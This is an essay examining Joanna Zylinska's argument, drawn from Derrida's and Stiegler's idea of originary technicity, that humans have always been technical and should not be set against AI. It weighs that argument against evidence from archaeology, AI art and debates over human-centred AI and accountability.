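# Joanna Zylinska's originary technicity argument against setting humans against AI

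## What originary technicity means in Derrida, Stiegler and Zylinska

Originary technicity is the thesis that humans came into being with and through technology, so that there was never a pre-technological human. The idea comes from the French philosophers Jacques Derrida (1930–2004) and, above all, his student Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020). Joanna Zylinska, an artist and professor of media philosophy at King's College London, has applied it to current arguments about artificial intelligence. In her writing on bioethics, photography, extinction and AI-made art, she repeatedly criticizes the way people picture humans and machines on opposite sides.

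Zylinska opposes a view close to common sense, that humans were complete in body and mind before they began using tools and would still be human without them. Gary Hall, in *#Mysubjectivation*, traces this view to Aristotle, for whom technology is an instrument that people, who already exist without it, add from outside to bring about some end. Anyone who holds this view can sensibly ask whether technology has grown too strong for humans. If humans never existed without technology, that question at least needs rewording.

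### The supplement: writing and memory

Derrida wrote less about tools than about writing, and about why philosophers ranked it below speech. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king objects to the gift of writing because people who rely on it will stop exercising their memories. He assumes that real memory is internal and complete on its own, and that writing is an external aid that may harm it. Derrida uses the term "supplement" for something that people treat as an external addition but that turns out to have been needed from the start.

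Writing is added to memory as an aid, but the aid is needed because memory already fails without it. Even remembering without writing depends on features associated with writing. To remember a name, a person has to bring it back later, in new circumstances, so the name must be repeatable and must outlast the moment that produced it. These same features made writing look second-rate, since a letter also works when its writer is absent. Ben Roberts, in *Stiegler Reading Derrida*, states Derrida's general result that the characteristics philosophers ascribe to writing are already at work in all language, including speech. Inner memory therefore already depends on something like inscription.

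If Derrida is right, memory and speech share a structure with writing. It does not follow that nobody remembered anything before there were scripts, which would be false, and the argument so far does not concern flints or hands. Getting from "memory has always worked like writing" to "humans have always been technical" requires giving actual tools the role that Derrida gave the supplement.

### Stiegler, Leroi-Gourhan and the flint blade

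Stiegler did this in *Technics and Time*, a multi-volume work that began to appear in French in 1994. "Technics" is his word for all tools, techniques and made things, including writing and other memory supports. Philosophers since Plato had dismissed technics as passing and inessential. Patrick Crogan's *Bernard Stiegler* describes the first volume as an effort to bring it back into the question of what a human is.

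Much of the material came from André Leroi-Gourhan, a French palaeoanthropologist. In his account, upright posture freed the hands to hold tools, and the face, no longer needed for grasping, could develop for speech. Bodies and tools then changed together over a very long time. Human evolution therefore includes the evolution of objects outside the body.

Stiegler thought Leroi-Gourhan failed to carry his argument through. Leroi-Gourhan accepted that toolmaking shaped the body, but he still needed what Stiegler called a second origin, a separate moment at which creative or symbolic thought arrives. This brings back the idea of a human who is complete apart from tools. Stiegler argued instead that "the interior is constituted in exteriorization". On his account, remembering, planning and anticipating took shape in the handling of flint, and no mind existed beforehand to express itself in it.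 He calls the human the "who" and the tool the "what", and holds that human and tool invent each other, in the sense that each is nothing without the other.

The mechanism is epiphylogenesis, the passing on of individual experience through made objects instead of genes. A salmon's eggs carry nothing it learned during its life. Humans inherit through objects as well as genes, and those objects can preserve what one person learned.

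A woman might spend years learning to strike long blades from a flint core, including where to hit, at what angle, and how to prepare the edge. When she dies, none of this skill is in her genes. Later, people who never met her find one of her blades in a cave. They can cut with it at once, without her years of practice. As Crogan puts it, the knapped flint also preserves the memory of the gestures that produced it, because the scars show where the blows fell and in what order. With patience and many failed attempts, the finders may work back to her technique and begin where she stopped. Their children grow up among blades and come to expect things that a group without blades could not. The example illustrates Stiegler's claim about time, which is that a tool comes from a past its user did not live, and the user picks it up with a view to something that has not happened yet.

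The blade passes on less than the theory can suggest. Someone who finds it but has never watched anyone knap may be able to use the edge without learning how to make one, and people learn much of a craft by watching others. Stiegler recognized such differences, at least for writing. Roberts reports his argument that readers can't understand pictographic tablets if they didn't know the events recorded, whereas anyone who knows the code can read an alphabetic text. How much of a person's life an object preserves depends on the kind of object, which is why Stiegler wanted a history of technics as well as a general principle.

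### Whether technics had a beginning

Stiegler broke with Derrida on this point. Both had read Leroi-Gourhan, from whom Derrida took the notion of a programme. Derrida extended it to cover the genetic inscription that regulates an amoeba, alphabetic writing and electronic card indexes, all of which store something for later. He calls this process *différance*, a deliberate misspelling that combines differing and deferring. The process has no first moment, so exteriorisation has "always already begun".

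Stiegler answered that living things did at some point begin to store their experience in flint tools as well as in genes, and that Derrida had left this transition unexamined. He also charged Derrida with indecision about *différance*. It was supposed to cover the whole history of life, yet Derrida described it as joining the living to the non-living, which Stiegler thought happened only once there were tools.

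Roberts sides with Derrida, and his best argument is about DNA. Genes tie a living creature to its dead ancestors, and selection works partly through death, so life depended on the non-living long before anyone made tools. Roberts thinks Stiegler missed this because he took "non-living" to mean "inorganic". Stiegler's break between genes and tools then restores the old division between nature and culture. Roberts quotes the philosopher Richard Beardsworth on the irony that this leaves biological life before humans out of originary technicity entirely and makes the human exceptional again.

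The point about the wall seems right, but a difference can be real without being absolute. A genome, for example, does not record how to prepare a striking edge. Derrida allowed that the history of the trace has "rigorously original levels", so part of the disagreement is about which levels deserve a book-length study.

Roberts takes another objection from Geoff Bennington, the philosopher he credits with the phrase "originary technicity". The objection is that if technics makes knowledge and history possible, Stiegler cannot write its history, because he would need to stand outside the thing his own knowledge depends on. This is less convincing than the point about DNA. People study eyes by looking at them, and the circularity does not obviously stop them. The objection is still a useful warning against mixing claims about actual tools with claims about the conditions of all experience.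 A find in a Kenyan riverbed is relevant to claims about tools, but it cannot settle what makes experience possible.

Archaeological evidence could count against Stiegler's version, which is about humans in particular. Derrida's version avoids that risk, but it also applies to amoebas, so we learn little about humans from it.

### Stone tools, fossils and other animals

Stiegler's version needs at least an approximate date, but his readers make one hard to find. Hall says Stiegler starts the process in the Upper Palaeolithic, which began roughly 50,000 years ago. Flaked stone is far older than that, and the date also fits poorly with Stiegler's own description of a passage "of the cortex into flint", since the brain had done most of its growing by then.

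In 2015, Sonia Harmand and her colleagues announced that they had found stone tools about 3.3 million years old at Lomekwi, west of Lake Turkana in Kenya. The oldest fossil that researchers commonly assign to the genus *Homo*, a partial jaw from Ledi-Geraru in Ethiopia, is about 2.8 million years old. On present evidence, the tools are about half a million years older than the fossil.

This evidence supports the thesis in its negative form, that humans did not exist first and take up tools later. If "human" means a member of *Homo*, every known human lived after hominins had begun to flake stone. The evidence fits less well with the claim that human and tool invented each other, because stone tools seem to have appeared before *Homo*, made by an earlier and probably smaller-brained hominin. A new fossil could close the gap, and some archaeologists doubt that the Lomekwi stones lay securely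 in the layer used to date them. But even a perfect match in dates would only show that humans and tools appeared together. Showing that toolmaking shaped the hand and the brain requires evidence from anatomy, diet and a long series of fossils.

A defender of the claim that there was never a pre-technological human could extend the word "human" back to whoever made the stone tools at Lomekwi. But if depending on tools is what makes a creature human, the claim becomes true by definition and archaeological evidence is irrelevant to it.

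Other animals pose a different difficulty. Chimpanzees in West Africa crack nuts with stone hammers, and New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs, so tool use alone does not produce a human. A defender of Stiegler can appeal to epiphylogenesis and say that a chimpanzee's hammer stores nothing. That is not quite right, because hammers and anvils stay behind under the nut trees, and young chimpanzees practise with stones that older ones have used. Humans seem special in how far their inheritance builds up, one improvement on top of another. This difference is very large, but it is one of degree, so "rupture" is a strong word for it.

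In *Playing God, Playing Adam*, Zylinska (2010) grants that researchers have found supposedly unique human features and behaviours in other species, and in a footnote she faults Stiegler for bringing back the divisions between human and animal and between culture and nature. In *AI Art*, Zylinska (2020) describes *tekhnē*, the Greek word for both art and craft, as part of the fabric of "human and nonhuman life". She is therefore closer to Derrida on how widely technicity applies, but her examples of flint, fire and clothing are Stiegler's. These positions are hard to combine, because if technicity belongs to life in general, it cannot also mark the arrival of humans. She can still claim that no human ever lived without technology, which is the part of her argument that the evidence supports best.

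### The idea in Zylinska's work before AI

Zylinska used the idea long before she wrote about AI. The cyborg, a hybrid of organism and machine, recurs throughout two books she published in 2001 and 2002. In a later essay, she explains that it stood for human kinship with other creatures and for the dependence on technology that Stiegler calls originary technicity. In *Bioethics in the Age of New Media*, Zylinska (2009) draws on Derrida, Stiegler and Emmanuel Levinas, a philosopher of responsibility to others, for an ethics that begins from what is other than the self. Her cases include Eduardo Kac's fluorescent rabbit and a television makeover show involving plastic surgery.

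The 2010 article, which is about human enhancement, develops the idea much more fully. Jürgen Habermas largely opposes enhancement, while John Harris and Ronald Dworkin defend it. Zylinska finds that both sides assume a self-contained person whom technology later spoils or improves. She counters this assumption by retelling, through Stiegler, a myth from Plato's *Protagoras*. Epimetheus gives strength, speed and shells to the animals and has nothing left for humans, so Prometheus steals fire and skill in the arts to make up for the mistake. Humans in the myth have no quality of their own, and what completes them lies outside them. If that is their condition, she argues, it makes no sense to be "for" or "against" enhancement as such. One can only ask which enhancements are politically and culturally desirable, and she says explicitly that this does not mean anything goes.

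Harris accepts that enhancement has been with humans from their beginnings, and his own list of enhancement technologies includes shelter, clothing, cooking and language. Yet he remains a liberal individualist. Zylinska replies that he has not faced the radical consequences of what he admits. She may be right, but she also concedes that the history does not establish those consequences by itself. It takes a further argument to get from "humans always had tools" to "the individual person is the wrong starting point for ethics". A child, for example, owes its existence to its parents but still becomes a distinct person.

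Zylinska acknowledges that accepting originary technicity may be "a very big 'if' for some". She prefers Stiegler's first volume to the later ones partly because he seems to know there that he is telling a story about origins. But if it is a story, it cannot serve as evidence when someone doubts it.

Sarah Kember and Zylinska (2012), in *Life after New Media*, extend originary technicity from tools to media. Scholars of new media had mostly studied objects such as computers, mobile phones and e-book readers. Kember and Zylinska propose to study mediation, a process at once economic, social, psychological and technical, and they deny that it is a layer between a producer and a consumer who exist independently of it. Rafico Ruiz (2013), in a review also titled *Life After New Media*, reports that they follow Stiegler in making mediation the "originary logic" of media, in which people and media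 technologies emerge together and shape each other. Originary technicity now describes a continuous process that includes Facebook and face transplants as well as flint tools. If everything is part of one process, however, someone has to decide where one thing stops and another starts. Kember and Zylinska call these divisions "cuts" and treat making them well as an ethical task, drawing on Henri Bergson's creative evolution and Derrida's *différance*.

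When Celis and Ortuzar Kuntsmann (2021) asked Zylinska about the main philosophical influences behind the claim in their title, *We Have Always Been Artificially Intelligent*, she credited the concept of originary technicity to Stiegler and said that it builds on Gilbert Simondon's notion of subjectivity emerging through technology. Simondon (1924–1989) was a French philosopher who treated the individual as the unfinished result of a process he called individuation, whereas most philosophers had started from the individual. He also studied machines as lineages that develop by their own logic, and Crogan shows that Stiegler adopted both ideas. In her answer, Zylinska also mentioned cybernetics, the media philosopher Vilém Flusser, and feminist and post-colonial critics, but not Derrida.

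Derrida's influence on the argument in *AI Art* is mostly indirect, through the supplement and *différance* as Stiegler reworked them. The book cites Simondon and Stiegler when it describes humans becoming human with fire, sticks and stones. The only Derrida title in its bibliography is *The Truth in Painting*, a book about art and its frames. The books of 2009 and 2012 draw on him more directly. In the 2010 article, Zylinska speaks of a "deconstructive logic" between humans and technology, but she quotes the critic Timothy Clark's account of deconstruction.

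## From technical humans to artificial intelligence: the steps of the argument

In the introduction to *AI Art*, Zylinska describes human activity, art included, "as having always been technical, and thus also, to some extent, artificially intelligent". A lot hangs on the "thus". Plenty of people who accept that humans have always had tools would not go on to call themselves artificially intelligent. Celis and Ortuzar Kuntsmann told her that many would now agree that art and technology have always been connected, but that her conclusion about intelligence seemed more daring. She never sets the argument out as a list, but her answer to them and the book together give four steps:

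1. Humans came into being with technology, and there was never a pre-technological human.
2. Human intelligence, language and art are products of that relation with technology.
3. Human intelligence is therefore already partly artificial.
4. To set the human against the machine is therefore to compare two things that were never separate.

The first step is originary technicity. In the interview, Zylinska goes on to say that humans developed all their mental, bodily and emotional capacities in conjunction with technology. On this view, language is also a technology, and it both signals and produces intelligence. Her list of the technologies and machines that have helped artists includes hallucinations, dreams, viruses and cultural conventions. The list is very mixed, since nobody made the viruses and it is hard to see what a dream has in common with a paintbrush, except that neither is the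 artist's conscious will.

The move to "partly artificial" is better than it first looks. When someone multiplies 347 by 86 on paper, the columns hold intermediate results that she would otherwise have to remember. She may manage without the paper, but she still needs numerals and a procedure that other people invented and that she learned at school. A blacksmith's hammer also changes his arm, but he still has the arm when he puts the hammer down. In the multiplication, the things people made are part of the thinking itself. This doesn't hold for all thinking, since babies recognize faces without numerals, but "partly" allows for that.

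Zylinska wants the conclusion because it rejects the idea of the artist as a lone genius who produces work from the bottom of his soul. When Celis and Ortuzar Kuntsmann asked whether algorithmic art transfers intention from the author to the machine, she wondered whether intention had ever fully belonged to the author. If the author was always partly machinic, the transfer may have happened before anyone made anything. She would rather people study how humans and machines have evolved together.

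### Flusser's camera

Much of the detail comes from Vilém Flusser (1920–1991), a Czech-born philosopher who spent decades in Brazil. For Flusser, an apparatus is a machine together with its program and infrastructure, and its users act within it. Unlike hammers, scythes and paintbrushes, which work on matter, an apparatus also works on symbols.

Flusser's main case was the camera. A photographer chooses her pictures, but only from those the camera's program allows. The program also affects what she wants. She may want a waterfall to blur into a smooth white veil, but few people would have thought of wanting that picture before there were slow shutter speeds. Zylinska quotes Flusser's formula that the camera works as a function of the photographer's intention, while the intention works as a function of the camera's program. Flusser calls what is left to the photographer "programmed freedom".

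Readers of Flusser disagree about how much freedom this is. Zylinska stresses collaboration and describes photography as a kind of playful co-creation. Morris-Reich's reading in *Retreat from Nihilism* is much bleaker. He agrees that Flusser thought freedom needed rules, because without them nobody could predict what a choice would lead to. But in his reading, the apparatus imposes its rules from outside, so the only freedom available is resistance. He compares the photographer to a partisan in enemy-held territory, who can at most disturb a much stronger army for a while.

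In a passage excerpted in *imagination has turned into hallucination*, Flusser singles out experimental photographers, who try to put something into the image that is not in the camera's program. They know that they are "playing against the camera". This is a problem for Zylinska's argument because it sets a human against a machine. She could answer that the photographer is playing from inside, with the camera's own controls. Her view of creativity is also close to Flusser's, because she told Celis and Ortuzar Kuntsmann that it involves looking for whatever might push a system out of sync and open it up. But then opposing the machine isn't always a mistake, and may sometimes be a way to be free.

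Zylinska also extends Flusser's idea far beyond photography. In *AI Art*, she suggests that this algorithmic relationship predates industrial society and made humans human in the first place, when their technical objects were fire, sticks and stones. But Flusser introduced the concept of the apparatus to mark what was new about cameras compared with hammers, and a stick has no program. A stick does offer a limited range of uses for its user to choose from, but so does any object. That is a much weaker claim than the one about the camera, whose designers fixed the options in advance.

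She then turns to biology and writes that people's everyday functioning depends on executing a programme, the sequence of possibilities that the four bases of DNA allow. She denies that this is determinism, and says that artists, critics and spectators can still act and are still responsible for what they do.

The DNA example, however, supports a different conclusion from the flint example. People make flint tools, so dependence on them is a reason to call human intelligence artificial, but nobody made the human genome. If the genome is a program, which is contested, then humans are partly programmed, but so are plants. Some readers of the theory accept this. One endorser of Arthur Bradley's 2011 book on originary technicity, quoted by the bookseller Akademika, concludes that "Plants, animals, and human beings are chemical machines." Zylinska concludes more mildly that human creativity is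 partly computational. But a person could believe that because of DNA alone, without having a view on whether humans ever lived without tools.

### The Next Rembrandt

In Amsterdam in 2016, Microsoft and its partners unveiled *The Next Rembrandt*, a picture that looked like one of Rembrandt's paintings. The team used a deep-learning algorithm, which learns patterns from large numbers of examples, to analyse more than 300 scans of his works and identify their most characteristic features. They turned the results into a new image of a white man with facial hair, dark clothes, a white collar and a hat, then 3D-printed it with ink that imitated the texture and depth of oil paint.

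People mostly wanted to know whether the computer's work could pass as human. Zylinska attributes some of this interest to the fun of a guessing game and the pleasure of seeing experts fooled. The artist Joseph Rabie replied on a mailing list that a Rembrandt-painting computer was only an algorithm, and that the result was the science of perception, not art. *New Scientist* argued that if code can capture the style of highly original composers, then some of the best artists are more machine-like than people would like to think.

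Zylinska argues that people who ask "can computers be creative?" treat the computer as an imperfect approximation of a self-contained human who decides and acts from his own resources. But if humans have always worked through tools and conventions, no human has ever met this standard. Rembrandt, for example, had pigments, patrons, a workshop and the habits of Dutch portraiture. It makes little sense to compare a computer with an artist who never existed, so she replaces the question with "in what way can the human be creative?"

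The inference from *New Scientist* is weaker than she allows. A program can reproduce the regularities in a set of finished works even if the artist didn't work by following them. Astronomers can likewise calculate a planet's path even though the planet does no calculating. Rembrandt's late paintings also look very different from his early ones, so his next painting might have been unlike anything in the scans.

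Zylinska does not like the picture either. She calls this kind of work, known as style transfer, "pure mimicry" that only repeats what is already there, and contrasts it with Aristotle's idea of art as an imitation of nature that also adds something. She prefers a more critical sense of art, in which artists create new forms of expression to say something different about the world or to intervene in it.

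This comes close to answering the question she calls misguided, whether this computer was creative. She thinks it wasn't, and she judges it by something human artists sometimes achieve. So the old question still seems valid, provided that whoever asks it has first worked out what human creativity is. Her new question is a good one to ask first, but it doesn't replace the old one.

In her own account of creativity, Zylinska rejects both repetition of the same and creation out of nothing. She draws on the philosopher A. N. Whitehead, for whom creativity is change that comes about as organisms act on their environments. She also takes from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden the idea that being creative means leaving an established path. This idea is too broad on its own, as she pointed out to Celis and Ortuzar Kuntsmann, because Boris Johnson and Donald Trump also left the established path,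 as do Silicon Valley companies that break things to see what happens. Deciding which departures are worth having requires a further political judgement, which she doesn't claim to derive from the theory of creativity.

The artist Leonel Moura's drawing robots suit Zylinska's account better than *The Next Rembrandt* does. These small vehicles draw coloured lines across a large sheet as they react to their surroundings and to one another, and nobody designs the picture beforehand. Moura compares his algorithm to a novelist's schooling, since no one credits the novel to the teacher. Zylinska enjoys the mischief in this and thinks it challenges only an old-fashioned, masculine idea of genius. The comparison is appealing but imperfect, because a pupil also has experiences outside school.

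She kept this general view after image generators such as Midjourney and DALL-E 2 became available to the public. In *Talking to Joanna Zylinska* (2023), an interview with Vertedor, she suggested, as devil's advocate, that human creativity has "perhaps always been algorithmic", with computers as only the latest stage. She added that the most interesting results have involved a glitch. She also said she did not mean to dismiss justified worries about creative workers or excuse companies that had taken human work without paying for it.

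### Two meanings of "artificial"

A pocket calculator and a person doing sums on paper are both "artificially intelligent", but in different senses. The person depends on things that people have made. Engineers built the calculator to compute, and it gives the answer even to someone who can't multiply. Zylinska's argument works only if "artificial" keeps one meaning throughout. If it means dependent on tools, humans and AI systems share a long history but may still work quite differently. If it means engineered to compute, the history of flint tools is no evidence that human intelligence was ever artificial.

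Zylinska has three replies to this. One is the qualifier "to some extent", which keeps her from claiming that people are AI systems. The qualifier helps, but it leaves unclear in what sense the word applies, and the title of the interview, *We Have Always Been Artificially Intelligent*, omits it.

Zylinska also argues from etymology. She points out that "artificial" goes back to the Latin *artificium*, which meant art, craft and skill as well as trickery, and she connects this with the Greek *tekhnē*. Skilled human activity is therefore artificial in an older sense of the word, and she is entitled to revive that sense. But the researchers who adopted "artificial intelligence" as the name of their field in the 1950s were talking about machines, and most people who worry about AI today mean machines too. The older sense can't show that they have misunderstood what they are worried about.

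Her best reply is that humans and machines remain different. She told Celis and Ortuzar Kuntsmann that recognizing the entanglement of humans and machines does not make everything indistinguishable or turn the world into one big flow of matter and energy. She told Pacovsky in *In Conversation* that she treats the nonhuman as already contained in the idea of the human, and that critical posthumanism does not mean moving on from humans to an android, a cyborg or AI. She even thinks AI models might one day develop a form of communication that makes sense to them and bypasses human understanding.

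This answers the charge of confusion, but it weakens the last step of the argument. If humans and machines differ, and machines could come to differ much more, then it must be possible to compare them, and they may also come into conflict. Something can owe its existence to another thing and still need protection from it, as a port does from the sea. The argument does support the claim that humans and machines were never independent of each other. That is enough to answer anyone who imagines a pure humanity separate from machines, but it doesn't answer someone who says that a particular machine is bad for particular people.

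Zylinska also keeps one task for humans. She says in the 2021 interview that intention may be spread across people and devices, but that humans still have to give an ethical account of the arrangement, and that nobody knows whether machines will be able to reflect on ethics. The reviewer for Burlington Contemporary similarly writes that the question of human agency becomes "paradoxically more central" as the boundary between human and nonhuman elements shifts, though this is less paradoxical if the boundary was never supposed to vanish.

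### What the premise explains about AI

Another worry is that we can't learn much about AI from a claim about everything human. Stefan Herbrechter's *Posthumanism ‘Without’ Technology, or How the Media Made Us Post/Human* begins with a question he credits to Louis Armand, "What – if anything – is technical about originary technicity?" Herbrechter answers that the origin need not be technical at all. He notices that Stiegler, describing how human and tool invent each other, says that the tool *mediates* between a living being and its surroundings. Herbrechter argues that mediation must then come first and that tools are only one form of it, and he calls this "originary mediality".

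For anyone who wants to understand AI, this makes matters worse, because mediation covers even more than technology does. Herbrechter's objection to the whole style of argument is more useful. He grants that theorists' habit of saying we "have always already been" or "have never been" something can be strategically useful, but thinks it shrinks history and makes it harder to see who is acting in it. "We have always been artificially intelligent" is a sentence of this type. If it is equally true of a cave painter and of someone typing a prompt into an image generator, it can't explain what changed between them.

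Zylinska replies that the general claim is not enough. She told Celis and Ortuzar Kuntsmann that feminist and post-colonial critics have shown that not all machines are "born equal", so one has to examine what particular technologies do. She counts policing and education as technologies. Policing treats different people very differently, and education can be both productive and oppressive. In *AI Art*, she asks who made today's AI, whose lives it improves, and whom it fails to see.

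Her own artwork *View from the Window* (2018) is one such examination. She made it with workers from Mechanical Turk, an Amazon marketplace where people do small online jobs, such as labelling images, that would cost too much to program a computer to do. Amazon calls it "artificial artificial intelligence", and customers know the workers only by ID numbers. Zylinska hired a hundred of them, asked each to photograph the view from a window, and made a film from the pictures. The pictures showed that people who had been functioning as part of a machine each lived in a particular place. She told Vertedor that she might have contributed to unfair working conditions by using the platform, and that this problem was part of the work.

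The film does show viewers something specific to AI, which is that some of what looks like machine intelligence is poorly paid human labour. Originary technicity may have helped Zylinska look for this labour, since she already expected to find humans and machines mixed together. But the finding doesn't depend on that premise, because someone who believed that humans were complete before they used tools could watch the film and also object to the low wages.

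## Against humanist and human-centred accounts of AI

Human-centred AI is an approach in policy, research and industry based on the view that AI should serve human needs and values and remain under human control. The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, collects several definitions. IBM researchers want systems that "amplify and augment rather than displace human abilities" and keep people in control. The European Union's version centres on human values and fundamental rights, on the ground that humans have a unique moral status. Ryan (2024), in *We're only human after all*, counts 27 universities with laboratories for human-centred AI.

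The best case for human-centred AI doesn't depend on a theory of what a human is. Suppose a welfare office uses a program to decide who gets a disability payment, and the program wrongly rejects a man's claim. He needs someone who can review and reverse the decision. If he has lost his flat in the meantime, he also needs someone to hold responsible, and nobody can sue or sack the program. And if the office saves money while claimants like him do worse, it's fair to ask whom the program is meant to benefit. So people should stay in control of AI, answer for what it does, and benefit from it. Someone can believe all of this and also believe that humans have always depended on tools.

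Zylinska criticises humanism, the view that the human is a self-contained, rational subject who stands apart from tools and directs them. She finds this view in much of what people call AI ethics, but she doesn't name human-centred AI as her opponent, so applying her critique to it is an inference. The article *Humans "in the Loop"?* draws on posthumanism to directly question talk of "human-centered AI" that treats human control over nonhuman intelligences as the solution.

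### Asimov's laws and the rational subject

In *AI Art*, Zylinska starts from the three laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's story collection *I, Robot* (1950). A robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm. It must obey humans unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. She calls these rules "mechanical, reductive and naively humanist", because the robot in them is a cut-down version of a human and exists to obey.

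Zylinska also thinks the laws fail in real situations because people are less rational than the laws require. Someone who jumps into a river after a drowning child does so without consulting a principle, and a pilot over a supposed enemy target may have a split second to decide whether to fire. Zylinska describes these people as acting robotically. She adds that humans are "glitchy" too, so sooner or later somebody will upset the system through stupidity, malice or curiosity.

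Asimov showed how his laws could fail. In his story "Runaround", a robot on Mercury gets a casual order to fetch selenium from a pool that is dangerous to it. The second law, to obey orders, and the third, to protect itself, balance so exactly that it runs in circles round the pool. Zylinska credits Asimov with working out ethics in fiction, and she wants artists to do the same for AI. Her criticism therefore applies to people who treat the laws as a serious moral code, not to the man at the welfare office, whose right of appeal exists because machines and officials make mistakes.

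Zylinska's larger complaint is that traditional moral theory assumes a disembodied rational subject and passes off the values of a particular culture as universal. Applied to AI, it treats the machine as an extension of the human and ignores the possibility that AI could develop an intelligence people would not recognize, as they long failed to recognize intelligence in octopuses.

Originary technicity supports part of the case against humanism. If people have always thought with the help of things they made, a theory about minds without bodies or tools doesn't describe any real person. But the point about false universals is a historical claim about power, and it would be just as true if the first humans had owned no tools. It is also doubtful that holding people responsible requires the humanist subject, since courts regularly judge drunk drivers, frightened soldiers and careless companies.

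### Shared goals and company ethics

Zylinska has a better argument against "beneficial AI", the cosmologist Max Tegmark's phrase for a future general AI whose goals would match those of humans. She replies that humans have never aligned their goals with one another, even on the value of human life, and that they have built political systems that value some lives above others. An engineer trying to align a machine with human goals will have to take sides on abortion, meat and borders, or leave those decisions to someone else. In *Interview with Benedetta Milani*, Zylinska (2026) similarly argues that the supposedly universal "we" of environmental writing has usually been White, Christian and male.

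This doesn't make beneficial AI impossible. People who disagree about most things can still agree that a machine should not poison the water supply, and they can vote on some of the rest. But the argument does show that someone has to decide whose goals count, which the phrase "aligned with human goals" makes easy to forget. It doesn't depend on originary technicity, though, and a humanist could also make it by drawing on history.

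Zylinska is also suspicious of corporate ethics. In *AI Art* she calls it a "smokescreen" for firms that hire moral philosophers and advertise their values while trying to get round national laws. She told Vertedor that a company can tick the ethics box by showing it has "considered" bias, representation or hate speech, and then carry on as before. She prefers regulation, and names the European Union, the US Congress and trade unions as bodies that can tell a company to stop.

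That brings Zylinska surprisingly close to the people she seems to be arguing with. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has presented the EU's AI Act as a contribution to global rules for "human-centric AI", so one of the regulators Zylinska relies on uses the language she distrusts. She could reply that a good law may be described in bad terms. That seems right, but then the terms matter less than her critique suggests.

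Her own ethics contains no list of rules. She told Vertedor that ethics as an account of how people should live soon turns into moralism or control without politics. Politics has to settle competing demands from many groups with unequal power, and it in turn needs an idea of justice and a minimum of responsibility. This explains how she can distrust ethical codes and still want laws. Her practical advice therefore comes from her politics, with very little from her account of the human.

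### The AI loop and the Oxford study

Zylinska (2024), in *After AI Art*, makes the most direct use of originary technicity against humanist talk about AI. She borrows the artist Helena Sarin's remark that "pretty much everybody is in the loop with AI", and uses "the AI loop" for a condition in which humans come into being together with AI. The loop includes machine translation, medical imaging, surveillance, the choices that Netflix and TikTok make for their viewers, and the stories people tell about these things. When someone pauses over a TikTok video, for instance, the pause affects what the app shows her next, which in turn affects what she will pause over tomorrow.

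Engineers use "human in the loop" to mean a person who checks what an automated system does and can overrule it, whereas in Zylinska's loop nobody is outside the system to do the checking. This is a problem for oversight, because a radiologist who has read scans with AI for ten years may have lost some of the independent judgement she needs to correct it. But a hospital can counter that loss, for example by having her read some of the scans unaided. If everyone is always in the loop, we can't use the idea to distinguish this hospital from one that does nothing.

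Zylinska tests the idea on *AI and the Arts*, a 2022 report by Anne Ploin and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute. The researchers interviewed artists and scholars who worked with machine learning. Some artists tried to make the models fail, while others explored what the models could do well. Several described physical strain, such as cramp from taking huge numbers of photographs for a dataset or tired eyes from sorting through large numbers of outputs. The researchers described humans and AI as complementary, and concluded that humans are still needed to make work that means something to other humans.

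Zylinska admits that this conclusion is hard to dispute, but it bothers her that the researchers come out so firmly "on the side of humanity", as if working closely with machines threatened people's lives as well as their livelihoods. She writes that by keeping humanity and technology as separate categories, the report perhaps closes off "the recognition of humans' originary technicity".

The criticism seems unfair to the report, which examines who does what in a studio and needs two categories to do so. If the artist builds the dataset and picks the outputs, that remains true however humans and tools developed in the Palaeolithic. In *The question of the human in philosophy of technology*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan (2017) argues more generally that artefacts are built "by, for, with and against human beings", so explaining artefacts always involves explaining people. He grants that such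 explanations have often neglected the nonhuman side.

Zylinska also separates human from machine when assigning credit. Her article developed from a short 2023 video in which three AI-generated avatars read scripts by GPT-4, ChatGPT and herself. Some sentences from the scripts reappear in the article, and she assures readers, "for reasons of academic probity", that none of its written text came from automated models. The assurance is sensible, and she has always said that humans and machines differ. But it leaves her with the smaller complaint that the Oxford report includes too little about how working with the models changes the artists.

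### Other critics of human-centred AI

Guest's starting point is the closest to Zylinska's, but she draws a different conclusion. She defines AI as any relationship in which an artefact appears to do some of people's cognitive labour. An abacus can count as AI, and so can the alarm clock that replaced the knocker-upper, whose job was to wake people for work. On this definition, AI is already human-centred and "cannot be any other way", because it always involves human thinking, often by workers the user never sees.

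Guest then asks what the relationship does to people. It can enhance their abilities, replace some of their labour without much effect, or displace it, in which case they lose skills and other people's work is hidden. A calculator doesn't harm an adult who knows arithmetic, but it can stop a child from learning to add. Zylinska also cares about hidden labour, as her film with the Mechanical Turk workers showed, but the AI loop gives her no comparable way to tell good cases from bad. Guest also still wants to centre humans, and she objects that hiding their labour makes this harder.

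Ryan draws on Michel Foucault's *The Order of Things*, which holds that "man", as both the one who studies and the thing studied, appeared in European thought only around the end of the eighteenth century and may disappear again. Ryan thinks this makes the human an unreliable standard for AI. He also finds a problem within the human-centred programme. Many of its supporters want people to combine their abilities with AI, which leaves unclear whether the human at the centre is the enhanced person or the one who refuses enhancement. Those who refuse might come to count for less, and Ryan recalls that the Nazis called Jews rats and that slave owners considered slaves subhuman.

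Foucault's claim is about a concept some two centuries old, whereas Stiegler's is about creatures that lived millions of years ago. Both could be right, but neither is evidence for the other. Ryan's examples also support a conclusion he may not want. What the Nazis said was false, and the obvious reply is to insist that Jews are human. The same applies to Zylinska's remark to Pacovsky that the Western concept of the human has been violent because it excluded many people, genders and races. The exclusion was wrong because those people had a claim to be included, so the natural remedy is a wider idea of the human.

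Braun and Meacham (2024), in *A Plea for (In)Human-centred AI*, take roughly this approach. They use the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard's idea of the "inhuman" to add performativity, vulnerability and novelty to the account of the human. They connect these with social recognition and with epistemic injustice, the wrong done to people who aren't believed because of who they are. They want to enrich human-centred AI rather than abandon it.

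### Who answers for the machine

The main objection to Zylinska is that blurring the line between humans and machines weakens accountability. A company can blame its system more easily if agency is spread across everything, and a victim finds it harder to claim protection as a human being.

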